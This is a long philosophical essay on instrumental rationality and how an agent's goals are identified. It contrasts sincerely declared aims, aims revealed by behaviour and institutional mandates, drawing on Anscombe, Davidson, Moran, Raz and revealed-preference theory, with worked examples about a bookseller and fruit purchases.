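# Instrumental rationality and the identification of goals: stated aims, behaviour and the kind of agent

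## What the test of instrumental rationality compares

Instrumental rationality is the fit between what an agent does and what it is trying to achieve, given what it believes. Someone who decides to give up smoking shows it if they then stop buying cigarettes, but not if they do nothing about the decision. Way gives this example in *Instrumental Rationality* and explains that philosophers care about the subject because some of them think instrumental rationality is all there is to being rational in action. If they are right, it is rational to be moral only when morality serves one's ends.

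Applying the standard requires knowing the agent's end, the means to it, and the agent's beliefs and behaviour. An end, or goal, is something the agent is trying to bring about, which makes it narrower than a desire. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, lists some ways people can want a thing without having it as an end. They may want to get it without trying, think they stand no chance, want something else more, or be too lazy to pursue it. Desires can also conflict without any fault in the agent. Way gives the example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight but also wants to see a film on its last night, and can't do both. Intending to finish the paper and then doing nothing about it, however, is a fault. An agent's behaviour also has effects that are not ends. For example, a bookshop may warm the flat upstairs, but that is not why the owner opened it.

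The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses "means" broadly, for anything that has some chance of helping to bring about the end. Flicking a switch causes light in a room, playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it. The test is whether the agent's behaviour, including what it leaves undone, suits its end and its beliefs about its circumstances and about what different steps would lead to. Someone whose end is murder can pass, because the test does not assess the merit of the end.

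### Coherence and success

Saying that behaviour suits an agent's end can mean either that the agent's attitudes cohere or that the behaviour achieves the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which only the first is true. A woman intends to drink a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, but it contains petrol. If she mixes the petrol with tonic, her attitudes cohere, but she does not get a gin and tonic.

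Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes the converse case. Someone believes that the thing she values is in one place and something worthless is in another, but has the two reversed. Through inattention to her own beliefs, she goes to the place she meant to avoid and finds what she wanted. Sobel holds that she has still made a mistake, even though she succeeded.

Judging coherence also requires different evidence from judging success. Kiesewetter and Worsnip say in *Structural Rationality* that an observer can recognise incoherence without knowing anything about the agent's situation. A person who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam and does not intend to take it is incoherent, whatever her grades or the cost of the training. The observer would need to know such things to judge whether medical school is a sensible plan. But recognising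 the incoherence still requires knowing what she intends, and the difficulty of identifying goals arises here.

### Means-end coherence

Philosophers have had to tighten the definition of incoherence several times. A first attempt might be that the agent intends an end, believes that something is a means to it, and refuses to intend that means. That is too broad. A person who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there may refuse to fly because she intends to go by sea, so the means must be a necessary one. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may believe that she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she expects to remove the tooth whether or not she intends it, though she does have to intend to use her instruments. The belief must therefore be that *intending* the means is necessary. And a new doctoral student need not intend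 now to submit the final paperwork for her degree, since she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. With these repairs the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arrives at the following condition. An agent is means-end incoherent at a time t if it

- intends at t to E,
- believes at t that it will E only if it intends at t to M, and
- does not intend at t to M.

An agent who intends E and believes that it requires M, but does not intend M, can resolve the conflict by coming to intend M, giving up E, or revising the belief. Several philosophers, including John Broome, defend a "wide-scope" reading of the requirement, on which the agent ought to avoid this combination but is not required to change any particular part of it. This reading is attractive because it avoids a problem that Way illustrates with a student who intends to pass a class and believes that cheating is the only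 way to do it. If anyone with such an intention and belief ought to take the means, the student ought to cheat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* records the objection that the three escapes are not equally good, because giving up the belief seems less rational than taking the means or dropping the end, and dropping the end can look more like evading the requirement than meeting it. The point about belief seems right wherever the agent's evidence has not changed. Dropping the end also raises a problem for observers, since someone who sees only that a person has not taken the means M cannot tell whether she is incoherent or has quietly given up the end E.

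Delay also complicates the test. Replying to his critics in *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) describes three people who delay, and finds none of them irrational. One decided two weeks ago to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight, still has two hours, and has not yet chosen between the bus and the underground. Another intends to retire to the seaside in twenty years and has no plan at all. The third is a smoker who believes that only stopping outright will work, but is still working up the courage to begin. Because of the words "at t", the condition above does not count the visitor or the future pensioner as irrational, since neither believes that he must intend anything now. Perhaps the same is true of the smoker. Raz doubts that a rule about timing could deal with every such case, because there is often no definite moment at which a permissible delay becomes irrational.

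Coherence and success are connected in one way. If the agent's belief about M is true and she does not intend M, she will not E. As the philosopher John Brunero has argued, incoherence therefore guarantees that either the belief is false or the intention fails, although coherence does not guarantee success.

### Failure and weakness of will

The drinker with the bottle of petrol fails because of a false belief. Other agents fail because something stops them, such as a strike that grounds every flight, or because they are unlucky. Some are clumsy. Raz mentions people who drop things and mix up left and right, and he denies that this makes them irrational, however much it harms them. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss Lois, who does not know that the piece of fish in front of her contains salmonella. Eating it would be bad for her but not irrational. So a bad result is at most a reason to look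 for irrationality. Before calling an agent irrational, one has to rule out ignorance, constraint and accident, and one has to know that the agent had the goal.

Weakness of will, by contrast, is acting against a goal that one still holds and judges more important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the standard definition, which Donald Davidson published in 1970: the agent does b intentionally, believes that an alternative a is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do a. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early tomorrow. Sam is not misinformed, nobody is forcing him, and he agrees that it would be best to abstain, but he goes on drinking.

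Some philosophers deny that anyone like Sam exists. R. M. Hare held that a person who sincerely assents to "I ought to do a" does a, if he can. Someone who does b instead either could not help it or did not really judge a to be better. On Hare's view, choices are a sure guide to judgments, which is close to the idea of revealed preference, a ranking of options inferred from an agent's choices. Against Hare, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites J. L. Austin's diner, who is served a dessert with one segment for each person at the table and calmly takes two. He could plainly have stopped at one, so compulsion does not explain his action, but it is harder to show that he still judged, while eating, that he should take only one. *Akrasia and Irrationality* (akrasia is the Greek term for acting against one's better judgment) warns that philosophers tend to credit the agent with the judgment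 because they suppose he would sincerely assent to it, but he may be deceiving himself, be confused, or have changed his mind.

Richard Holton instead defines weakness of will as the unreasonable abandonment of a resolution, an intention formed to withstand inclinations one expects to feel later. Suppose a runner resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she feels sluggish and stays in. On Holton's account she is weak-willed, even if she has by then persuaded herself that rest is best. She would not be weak-willed if she stayed in because she had broken her leg that morning. Holton thought he was describing what ordinary people mean by the phrase, though Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that he later became less sure of this.

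Philosophers also dispute whether weakness of will is always irrational. Nomy Arpaly imagines Emily, who believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, discounts her growing unhappiness and then quits on impulse. In fact her talents do not suit the subject and she has very good reasons to leave. Arpaly concludes that Emily acts rationally, even though she acts against her own best judgment. Traditionalists answer that Emily's thinking was still defective, however well things turned out. If the test is coherence, the traditionalists seem to be right, provided that Emily still had the goal of finishing. But her unhappiness is some evidence that she did not.

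### The bookshop

A woman owns a bookshop and its premises. The shop loses 400 a month, and she refuses a tenant who would pay 2,000 a month for the premises. If closing the shop would end the losses, refusing him leaves her 2,400 a month worse off. She says she wants to make a living, but her conduct suggests that she wants to spend her days among books. Profit is the shop's default goal, meaning the goal people normally presume it has because of the kind of entity it is.

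| Goal | Source of the goal | Does the refusal suit it? | What could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a living | What she says | No | She believes that the shop will soon earn enough to live on |
| To spend her days among books | What she does | Yes | She could have such days at a lower price, or her money is running out |
| To make a profit | What kind of entity a shop is | No | She expects future trade to bring in more than the rent |

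The conduct and the figures are the same throughout, and the verdict turns on the goal.

Suppose a shop owner keeps her shop open while a prospective tenant waits for her to let him the premises. To show that she is means-end incoherent about making a living, one would have to show that she intends to make one, believes that she will do so only if she now intends to let the premises, and does not intend to let them. If she expects a new school next door to double her sales, she lacks that belief. She may be badly wrong about the school, but her mistake would be factual. If she does have the belief and thinks that on balance she should accept the tenant, but puts him off every time he rings because she cannot face the empty shelves, that would be weakness of will. A passer-by could not tell the two cases apart, because in both the shop is open and the tenant is still waiting.

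If her goal is to spend her days among books, the favourable verdict is less secure than it looks. With 2,000 a month in rent, she could sit in a library all day or help out unpaid in somebody else's shop. If that would please her just as well, refusing the tenant is an expensive way to get what she wants. She passes the test easily only if her goal is narrower, such as keeping a bookshop of her own. Even then, she needs enough money to continue. Savings of 24,000 would cover the shop's losses for five years, but she also has living costs. The sole owner of a shop need not aim at profit, though people presume that shops do.

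### Do means and ends have a standard of their own?

If the bookseller fails, she seems to fail in a special way, because her means do not match her end. Raz argues that there is no such special kind of failure, though he accepts that people go wrong in these cases. Suppose a woman says she has resolved to buy a car, knows she cannot buy it without making an offer, and never intends to make one. She is at fault whether or not the car is worth buying. But her fault cannot be that she ignores a reason her end gives her, since ends do not give reasons by themselves. If they did, a would-be murderer could give himself a reason to buy poison just by making a death his goal. People can also have reasons to take steps toward ends they do not have. A mother who cares only for her career has reason to buy food for her two-year-old even though feeding the child is not among her ends.

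On this account, the car buyer goes wrong because her capacity to respond to reasons is not working properly. That capacity can break down in the same ways when a person is deciding which ends to have. A teacher who cares about teaching well and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential to it, but does not write them, is weak about means. A teacher who believes that he ought to care about teaching well, but does not, is weak about ends. Chronic dithering can likewise make a person miss the chance to realise an end or keep him from ever adopting one. Raz concludes that the same standards apply to means and ends, and that a distinct instrumental rationality is a myth.

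Sobel would rather widen the concept of instrumental rationality than drop it. His "broad" instrumental rationality covers failures to take the means to one's ends and failures to adopt the ends that one recommends to oneself. He calls these "executive" failures and contrasts them with "investigative" ones, in which a person is mistaken about what is worth pursuing. He compares this to the difference between validity and soundness in logic. Just as people can agree that an argument is valid while disagreeing about its premises, they can agree about what somebody ought to do given her aims while disagreeing about the aims. He also raises a problem for views that tie rationality to what the agent thinks valuable. If you think it is crazy to go to a party, decide to go anyway, and forget the beer that you ought to bring if you are going, you have made a practical mistake even though you saw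 no value in going.

Raz replied that this is "playing with words". If the same standards apply throughout practical life, calling them all instrumental adds nothing. Recommending an end to oneself is also only a metaphor, and it fits dithering badly because the ditherer does not yet know her own mind.

Much of this is indeed about a label. Both men could find the same fault in a bookseller who intends to make a living, knows what it takes and never does it. Sobel's contrast between execution and investigation is still worth keeping, because it lets us criticise her choice of means without taking a view on whether making a living is better than a life among books.

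In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan says that most later writers have come to see Raz's objections as part of a wider worry about whether coherence matters at all. But Sylvan thinks that means and ends raise a special problem. Someone who knocks before entering a friend's room is respecting the friend's privacy by knocking, and need not be using the knock to bring about some further result. The bookseller may think about her shop in a similar way. If opening it each morning is what a life among books consists of for her, the proposal that she take the rent and sit in a library is based on a mistake about her goal.

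Most goals show up in a person's attitudes, beliefs and actions over a long period, and where these signs conflict, the person may still have the goal and be failing at it. Some have argued that instrumental irrationality is impossible, because a person who does not pursue the means does not have the goal. Raz allows that this is nearly true of very simple goals. If a man does not reach for the glass on his desk, drinking from it now can hardly be his goal, and even then part of the evidence is that he feels no conflict or remorse about leaving it there.

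There are four main views on how to identify an agent's goal. The goal may be what the agent sincerely says it is, or what its behaviour reveals. It may be the goal that an interpreter would assign to make the best overall sense of everything the agent says and does. Or it may depend on the kind of entity the agent is, so that one presumes a firm seeks profit until there is evidence that it does not.

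## Goals as what the agent declares

The simplest way to find out what someone is trying to do is to ask. Some people would judge an agent's conduct by the aim it sincerely states. There are good grounds for this view, but they differ for people and institutions. When a bookseller says that she keeps her shop open to make a living, her listeners presume that she is right because she is talking about her own mind. When a legislature writes an aim into the statute that founds an agency, it gives the agency that aim, since the agency has no mind for anyone to know about and has not yet done anything.

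### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, argued that a person can say what she is doing without looking to see. She modelled this on how we know the position of our own limbs. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains that a man usually knows whether his knee is bent without inferring it from a tingle or any other separate sensation. Similarly, a woman walking to the refrigerator for milk does not watch her feet and infer where she is going. An onlooker has to infer this and may get it wrong.

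Anscombe accepted that people use their eyes when they act. Haddock, in *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, quotes her comparison with writing, in which the eyes are only an aid. Someone who writes with her eyes shut may stray off the line, but she knows which sentence she is writing without reading the page.

This kind of knowledge also separates a declared goal from a prediction. Speaks considers a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." If we ask why and she says she has failed every other exam in the course, she has given evidence, and her statement was a prediction. If she says she wants to annoy her parents, she has told us what attracts her about failing, and her statement expressed an intention. Because the same words can express either, a listener who wants to know the student's goal also has to ask why she says them.

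Donald Davidson objected that people can do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes his example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once and does not know whether the tenth is coming through. Some philosophers reply that he intends only to try. Others reply that he does know he is making ten copies, because a person can be doing something that he will not complete. The dispute matters much less for identifying goals than for theories of action, because Davidson grants that the man knows he is trying to make ten copies, and making them is his goal.

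Anscombe did not think that people could have any intention they liked just by announcing it. In one of her examples, a man pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says he does not care about that because he is only doing his job. She uses the case to ask whether a person's intentions are simply what he says they are. She also holds that we cannot say someone does one thing in order to achieve another if he admits that the first will not lead to the second. If the bookseller concedes that the shop will never earn her a living, she cannot be keeping it open to earn one, whatever she says, though she might still intend to make a living in some other way.

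### Why listeners presume that speakers are right

Philosophers call the presumption that speakers are right about what they believe or want first-person authority. In *First Person Authority* (1984), Davidson complains that most of them have described it without explaining it. They point out that people normally say what they believe or want without consulting evidence, but this doesn't explain the presumption, because claims made without evidence are not usually more reliable than claims made with it.

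Davidson found two other explanations no better. Gilbert Ryle held that we know our own minds the same way we know other people's, and merely have more chances to observe ourselves. A. J. Ayer compared the speaker to an eyewitness. But an eyewitness's word counts for little once we show that he is short-sighted or prejudiced. According to Davidson, a person never loses the special claim to be right about her own attitudes, even when others show that she is wrong.

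Davidson's own explanation starts from what the speaker and hearer both know. Suppose the bookseller tells a customer, "The shop will pay its way by spring," and both know that she holds this sentence true and that she knows what she means by it. It follows that she knows which belief she has expressed, but the customer may not, because he may have misunderstood her. He may take "pay its way" to mean covering the bills, when she means covering the bills and a wage for herself.

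Davidson defends the presumption that a speaker knows what her own words mean by imagining two people with no common language, left alone to learn to communicate. The hearer has only the speaker's sounds and the circumstances in which she makes them to go on. He can interpret her only if he finds a pattern in them, and if he does, her words generally mean what she intends them to mean, since there is no other standard by which she could be misusing them. She may slip now and then, but it makes no sense to suppose that she is generally wrong.

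The argument works better for beliefs than for goals. *First Person Authority* treats intention as a harder case. Whether someone intends to lock a door by turning a key depends on whether she wants to lock it, whether she believes that turning the key will do so, and whether that desire and belief cause her to want to turn the key. She has direct authority about the desire and the belief, but less about the causal connection. The dissertation *Triangulation, Interpretation, and First-Person Authority* makes the related point that Davidson explains how we know the content of our thoughts but not how we know which attitude we take to that content. The bookseller may know that she is thinking of the shop supporting her and still be wrong about whether she intends this or only hopes for it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge her conduct by the goal she states.

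### Avowal as making up one's mind

Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), distinguishes two questions that a person can ask about her own state of mind. The theoretical question is what she in fact thinks or feels about something, which she could answer from the evidence, as a biographer would. The deliberative question is what she is to think or do. She answers that by weighing reasons, and in answering it she makes up her mind.

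Moran argues that most questions about our own attitudes call for the deliberative approach, even when they sound theoretical. A woman who is asked whether she believes it is raining looks out of the window rather than reviewing her recent behaviour for signs of the belief. Moran calls this transparency, because she answers a question about her mind by considering the world. If someone asks the bookseller whether she intends to let her premises, she will likewise think about the rent, the shop and the tenant. When she says "No, I'm keeping the shop", she is avowing an intention, which commits her as well as describing her. This gives her word special weight on the point that Davidson left open, because it is up to her whether she intends to keep the shop.

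We usually defer to experts because they are likely to know. Parrott argues that we defer to people about their own beliefs, desires and intentions for a different reason, which is that a person can form these attitudes by judging what she ought to believe, desire or intend. If so, overruling her is more like making a decision for her than like doubting a witness.

But avowal does not free a person from the facts about herself. Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. When the gambler treats his resolution as a psychological fact and asks how strong it is, it looks weak, and no further evidence can strengthen it, because it exists only as long as he goes on endorsing it. He could evade the decision by telling his family that his chances of relapse are an empirical question on which they know as much as he does, or evade his history by declaring that he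 hereby renounces it. Moran regards both as bad faith. Someone who says that he is going to bed at midnight cannot simply add that he never keeps such resolutions, because he has told his listeners what will happen as well as what he has decided. They may fairly hold his record against him.

### Intentions, wishes and ideals

People say they want many things that they are not trying to bring about. "I want to make a living from books" might express a plan, a daydream, or a conviction about what a good life would be. It states a goal in the sense needed here only if it expresses a plan.

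Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, explains the difference between intentions and desires by the role of intentions in planning. People settle some matters in advance to coordinate their actions over time and with one another. A plan makes this coordination possible only if its parts are consistent with each other and with what the planner believes, so intentions must be consistent in a way that desires need not be. The writer torn between a paper and a film may rationally want both, but would be irrational to intend both while knowing that only one is possible.

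Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes Bratman's list of the central facts about intentions: they control conduct, they have inertia, and they serve as inputs into further practical reasoning. Sinhababu thinks pairs of desires and beliefs can explain these facts, whereas Bratman thinks intention is a state of its own. Either way, we can turn the list into questions for the bookseller. Has she stopped considering plans that would prevent her from making a living? Does she treat the matter as settled unless something new comes up? Has she begun to work out how many books she must sell? If she answers no each time, she has probably declared a wish. An ideal is harder to tell apart from an intention, because a person may hold it firmly for decades and organise her opinions around it, but as with a wish, she can still make plans that are incompatible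 with it.

Bratman's test is a little too strict for goals in general, as one of his own examples shows. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but each shot is difficult and hitting either target earns a reward, so it makes sense to try for both. If he intended to hit each target, his intentions would be inconsistent with what he knows. Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either one in particular, although he may intend to try for each. Yet the player is plainly trying to hit the left-hand target, and he would be right to say so.

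The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. Someone believes she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she refuses to do, but she thinks there is a very small chance she could make it by bicycle. Perhaps she does not intend to arrive on time, but she can still aim to. Saying "I'm trying to" therefore counts as declaring a goal, as saying "I'm going to" does, though a listener should expect less from it.

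### What sincerity requires

A stated aim is sincere if the speaker believes that she has it, and she can be wrong about this. Anscombe noted that "I am going to do it" can turn out false either because the speaker was lying or because she meant it and then did not do it. We have to add a third case, which matters more here: the speaker sincerely reports an intention she does not have.

Davidson explains that such mistakes are possible because attitudes are dispositions that show themselves in various ways over time, so other people may gain evidence that overturns what a person says about herself. She may be wrong about whether she intends something or merely wishes for it. She may also have several aims and sincerely mention only the most respectable one. The bookseller's "I want to make a living" could be true and still leave out that she would accept a much smaller living to keep the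 shop. A sincere statement can also be imprecise. A living might mean 12,000 a year to her and 30,000 to her sister, and her refusal of a tenant may fit one figure but not the other.

So a defender of declared aims should claim only that a sincere declaration, though fallible, fixes the goal for the purposes of the test unless somebody gives a good reason to set it aside.

### How published aims create an institution's goals

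Very little of this carries over to institutions. A museum does not know without observation what it is doing, and its press officer learns its official purpose by reading the founding documents, as anyone else could. She may state that purpose sincerely, but the sincerity is hers and not the museum's. If published aims have authority, it must come from something other than self-knowledge or sincerity.

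The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes institutions that are organisations as structures of roles, which consist of tasks and the rules for performing them. On some accounts, these roles belong together because each contributes to the institution's ends. People who publish a charter or a statute set up the roles and state what they are for. They also decide which acts will count as the institution's own. For example, a treasurer who pays for something outside the permitted purposes has exceeded her authority.

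The aim of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, for example, is older than the institution. James Smithson, an English chemist who died in 1829, left his fortune to a nephew or, if the nephew died childless, to the United States to found an establishment "for the increase and diffusion of knowledge among men". The nephew did die childless. Congress accepted the bequest in 1836 but did not pass the act establishing the institution until 1846. For those ten years there was a purpose and a fund, but no staff and no conduct from which anyone could have inferred the purpose. A guide who repeats Smithson's phrase to visitors today is reporting the institution's aim, but Congress was not doing so in 1846, because the institution did not yet have an aim to report.

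In the act, Congress made the interest on the fund available to support the institution, put a board of regents in charge, and let them spend money not otherwise allotted as they judged best for promoting Smithson's purpose. That purpose also limited how the institution's officers could justify their plans. Joseph Henry, the physicist who became its first secretary, wanted to pay for original research and publish the results, while Charles Jewett, the librarian, wanted to build a great national library. They quarrelled until Henry dismissed Jewett in 1854. Each could claim that his plan would increase or diffuse knowledge, but neither could have defended it by saying that he had other purposes in mind.

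Outsiders could rely on the aim too. When Congress accepted the bequest, it pledged the faith of the United States that the money would go to the purpose Smithson had named. A naturalist who later gave the institution her specimens would have had some assurance that it would study or display them, and grounds for complaint if the regents had sold them to pay for a canal. Such reliance helps keep an aim in place, because once people have given money, taken jobs or made plans based on it, the officers cannot replace it without wronging someone.

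Not everyone accepts that an institution has an overall aim. *Institutions, functions, purposes* argues that the purposes built into institutions are mostly the local ones of their participants. Railway workers in the nineteenth century won work rules that served them rather than the railway, and a university's president, trustees, employees and donors all want different things from it and shape it accordingly. This seems right about how institutions get their features. But a charter still matters, because it gives participants who want different things the common basis they need for deciding which spending is proper. The essay does show that a published aim is at most part of an institution's goals, and that much of what happens inside an institution may have nothing to do with that aim.

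### How conduct can fail

The main advantage of taking declared aims as the standard is that it makes failure easy to understand. Anscombe illustrates this with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. *Intention* (Thompson 1998), an encyclopedia article on her book, explains that when a list does not match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective changes his list. If butter is on both lists but the basket contains margarine, the detective's error is in his record, while the shopper's is in what he did, which Anscombe calls a mistake "of performance".

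A declared aim is like the shopper's list. The bookseller's statement that she wants to make a living does not depend on whether she accepts the tenant, so we can compare her refusal with it and see that they conflict. An observer who infers her goal from her conduct is like the detective. He sees her refuse the rent and writes down "days among books", a goal that her refusal serves. If he revises his record to fit each choice she makes, he will never catch her making a mistake.

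Declarations also let agents find fault with themselves. A woman who has said she is giving up smoking can look at the packet in her hand and see that she has failed, without needing an observer to infer what she really wanted. An institution's staff can do the same. A Smithsonian curator in the 1850s could complain that money spent on the building was doing little for knowledge, and cite the founding act in support.

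The advantage, however, depends on fixing the aim before judging the conduct. A shopper who forgets the butter and then crosses it off his list has made the list match the basket, just as the detective would have done. People often do this, and not always dishonestly, since changing one's mind is a normal response to difficulty. This is harder for institutions whose aims are set out in a statute, because amending a statute takes a public vote. On this point the case for published aims is stronger than the case for personal ones, even though an institution has no first-person authority.

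### Self-ignorance

One weakness of the view is that people do not always know their own goals. Speaks thinks that self-deception defeats Anscombe's claim that people who act intentionally know why they are acting. A man may sincerely say that he works late to support his family when he does it to avoid them. He can describe what he does at the office without observing himself, but he is wrong about his purpose, which his statement was supposed to identify.

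Moran describes a woman in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from the analyst's interpretations and her own view of the evidence, that she feels betrayed by a dead parent. But when she asks herself whether the parent betrayed her, she answers no or cannot say. She can report the attitude but cannot avow it. If we took her avowals as final, we would have to say that she does not feel betrayed. Moran observes that we would need a reason to let the avowal outweigh all the other evidence, since it is only one piece among many.

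Defenders of first-person authority reply that even hidden goals are ultimately tested against what the agent says. Davidson points out that in psychoanalytic practice, often the only solid evidence that an unconscious attitude was there all along is that the patient comes to recognise it directly, without inferring it. Moran similarly says that the treatment aims to restore the patient's ability to speak for the attitude, and that better theories about herself would not be a substitute.

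The reply is a good defence of first-person authority, but it gives up an assumption the declared-aims view needs, that we can judge an agent's conduct by the aims they state at the time. If the man at the office admits after two years of therapy that he was avoiding his family, his admission shows that his earlier statement was wrong, and that anyone who judged his conduct by it misjudged him. Many people never make such an admission. How much this matters depends on how often people are wrong about their own aims, which is a question for experiments.

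### Declarations made for show

Speakers can also know their goals and state different ones. A candidate may tell an interviewer that she wants a long career with the firm when she means to leave within the year. For individuals, a defender of the view can correctly reply that only sincere declarations count, and hers is not sincere. But someone still has to find out whether a declaration is sincere, and the speaker's assurance cannot settle that. The interviewer will look at her past jobs and ask her friends. A sincere declaration may still define the goal, but he needs other evidence to tell which declarations are sincere.

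When an institution declares a goal, it is unclear whose sincerity would count, since a board may adopt a purpose that half its members privately think is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an institution's informal culture can compete with its official tasks and rules, so the staff may all be working towards something that no document mentions. Whether organisations actually pursue their official goals and corporate pledges is largely an empirical question.

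Defenders can reply that a mandate is binding even if the people who made it were insincere. Even if some members of Congress voted for the Smithsonian only to get rid of an awkward bequest, the regents still had to spend the money on knowledge. Similarly, a person who makes a promise she doesn't mean to keep is still bound by it.

This reply works where the published aim has consequences. It is much weaker if a company displays a mission statement in its lobby but no officer may refuse a payment because of it and no customer or employee could hold the company to it. Publishing the aim has then given nobody a reason to act differently.

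## Goals as what behaviour reveals

When a company's mission statement gives nobody a reason to act, people infer the company's goals from what it does. This is a general principle in two traditions. Economists infer how a person ranks her options from her choices, and call the result her revealed preferences. People who study organisations often repeat the management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Both approaches avoid the main weaknesses of declared aims because they don't rely on anyone's sincerity or self-knowledge.

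### From purchases to preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without the concept of utility. Nobody knew how to measure the utility a shopper got from her purchases, but anyone could record what she bought and at what prices. In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain the inference behind his method, which is that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who has bought basket A when she could have afforded basket B must not buy B on another day when she could afford A.

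Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Day | Cost of basket A (2 apples, 4 pears) | Cost of basket B (4 apples, 2 pears) | Basket she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 8 | A |
| Tuesday | 8 | 10 | B |

On Monday a shopper buys basket A for 10 when basket B costs 8. Her purchase reveals that she prefers A to B, since she could have bought B and kept 2. On Tuesday she buys B for 10 when A costs 8, which reveals the opposite preference. Whichever basket she prefers, on one of the two days she pays 2 more for the other one.

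The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it misses inconsistencies that appear only across three or more. Suppose a man buys one piece of fruit a day and never spends more than 2. On the first day an apple costs 2, a pear 1 and a plum 3, and he buys the apple. On the second day an apple costs 3, a pear 2 and a plum 1, and he buys the pear. On the third day an apple costs 1, a pear 3 and a plum 2, and he buys the plum. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they reveal that he prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, which is impossible if he has a single ranking. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that forbids such cycles of any length, and proved that a consumer whose demand obeys it buys as if she were maximising a utility function.

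Sydney Afriat extended the result in 1967 to a finite list of purchases, which is all an observer ever has. His slightly weaker condition allows for indifference by forbidding a circle only if, at some point in it, the shopper passed over a basket strictly cheaper than the one she bought. Afriat proved that a list of purchases meets this condition if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function would explain all of them.

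To find such a function, one looks for a number u for each basket, representing its utility, and a positive number λ for each day, which we can think of as the value to the shopper of an extra unit of money. For every pair of days s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t).

For the shopper in the table, this gives u(B) ≤ u(A) − 2λ(Monday) and u(A) ≤ u(B) − 2λ(Tuesday). The first inequality makes u(B) less than u(A) and the second makes it greater, so no such numbers exist.

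If she had bought 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday, she would have passed, because each day the other basket would have cost 11. We can then set both utilities at 0 and both λs at 1. Afriat's method gives a basket of *a* apples and *p* pears a utility equal to the smaller of *a* + 2*p* − 10 and 2*a* + *p* − 10. Both baskets she bought score 0, and no basket she could have afforded on either day scores higher.

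The theorem needs one assumption about what shoppers want, namely that they are never completely satisfied. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, every list of purchases would pass, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. So even in a theory this focused on behaviour, the observer assumes part of the goal before looking at the purchases.

### Inconsistency and failure

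A violation of the weak axiom shows that no single, stable ranking of the baskets explains the purchases, but the shopper may still have got what she wanted both times. She might have been cooking on Monday for a friend who loves pears and on Tuesday for one who loves apples.

Consistent choices do not show that a person has achieved his goals. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a person who knows what would satisfy his desires but always picks whatever satisfies them least, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are perfectly consistent, so an economist could construct a utility function that he appears to maximise, but it would rank the options in the reverse order of his preferences. In a less extreme example, a manager receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks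 candidate A. An observer concludes that the manager thinks A is the better candidate, but he took the top file without considering the contents. Formal impossibility results suggest that no amount of further behaviour would by itself rule out such alternative explanations.

When the bookseller refuses a rent of 2,000 a month while the shop loses 400, the method implies that she would rather have the shop than an extra 2,400 a month. A single refusal cannot be inconsistent on its own. But suppose that the next month, with trade no worse, she lets the premises to somebody else for 1,500. She has now ranked the shop above a rent of 2,000 and a rent of 1,500 above the shop, although she surely prefers 2,000 to 1,500. An economist who holds her to one ranking can detect this inconsistency, whereas the detective who rewrites his list after every purchase could not, but the economist has to assume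 that she did not simply tire of the shop in between. And if she refuses every tenant until her savings run out, he will find no fault with her, even if she was trying to make a living all along.

### The last apple

Amartya Sen objected that a sensible person can violate the weak axiom. Applied to choices in general, the axiom implies that if someone picks an option from a set, she will also pick it from any subset that contains it. In Sen's example, a guest takes an apple when there are several on the table but leaves the last one for somebody else. Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that the guest cares about both eating an apple and not appearing greedy, and that both choices serve these concerns well. What she should choose depends on the other options, which Sen called menu-dependence.

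Economists can reply that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of several, but they can describe the options that way only if they already know that the guest cares about manners. Sen thought that people rank "comprehensive outcomes", which include how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. This seems right, and it means that a record of who ate which apple leaves out some of what the guest was trying to do.

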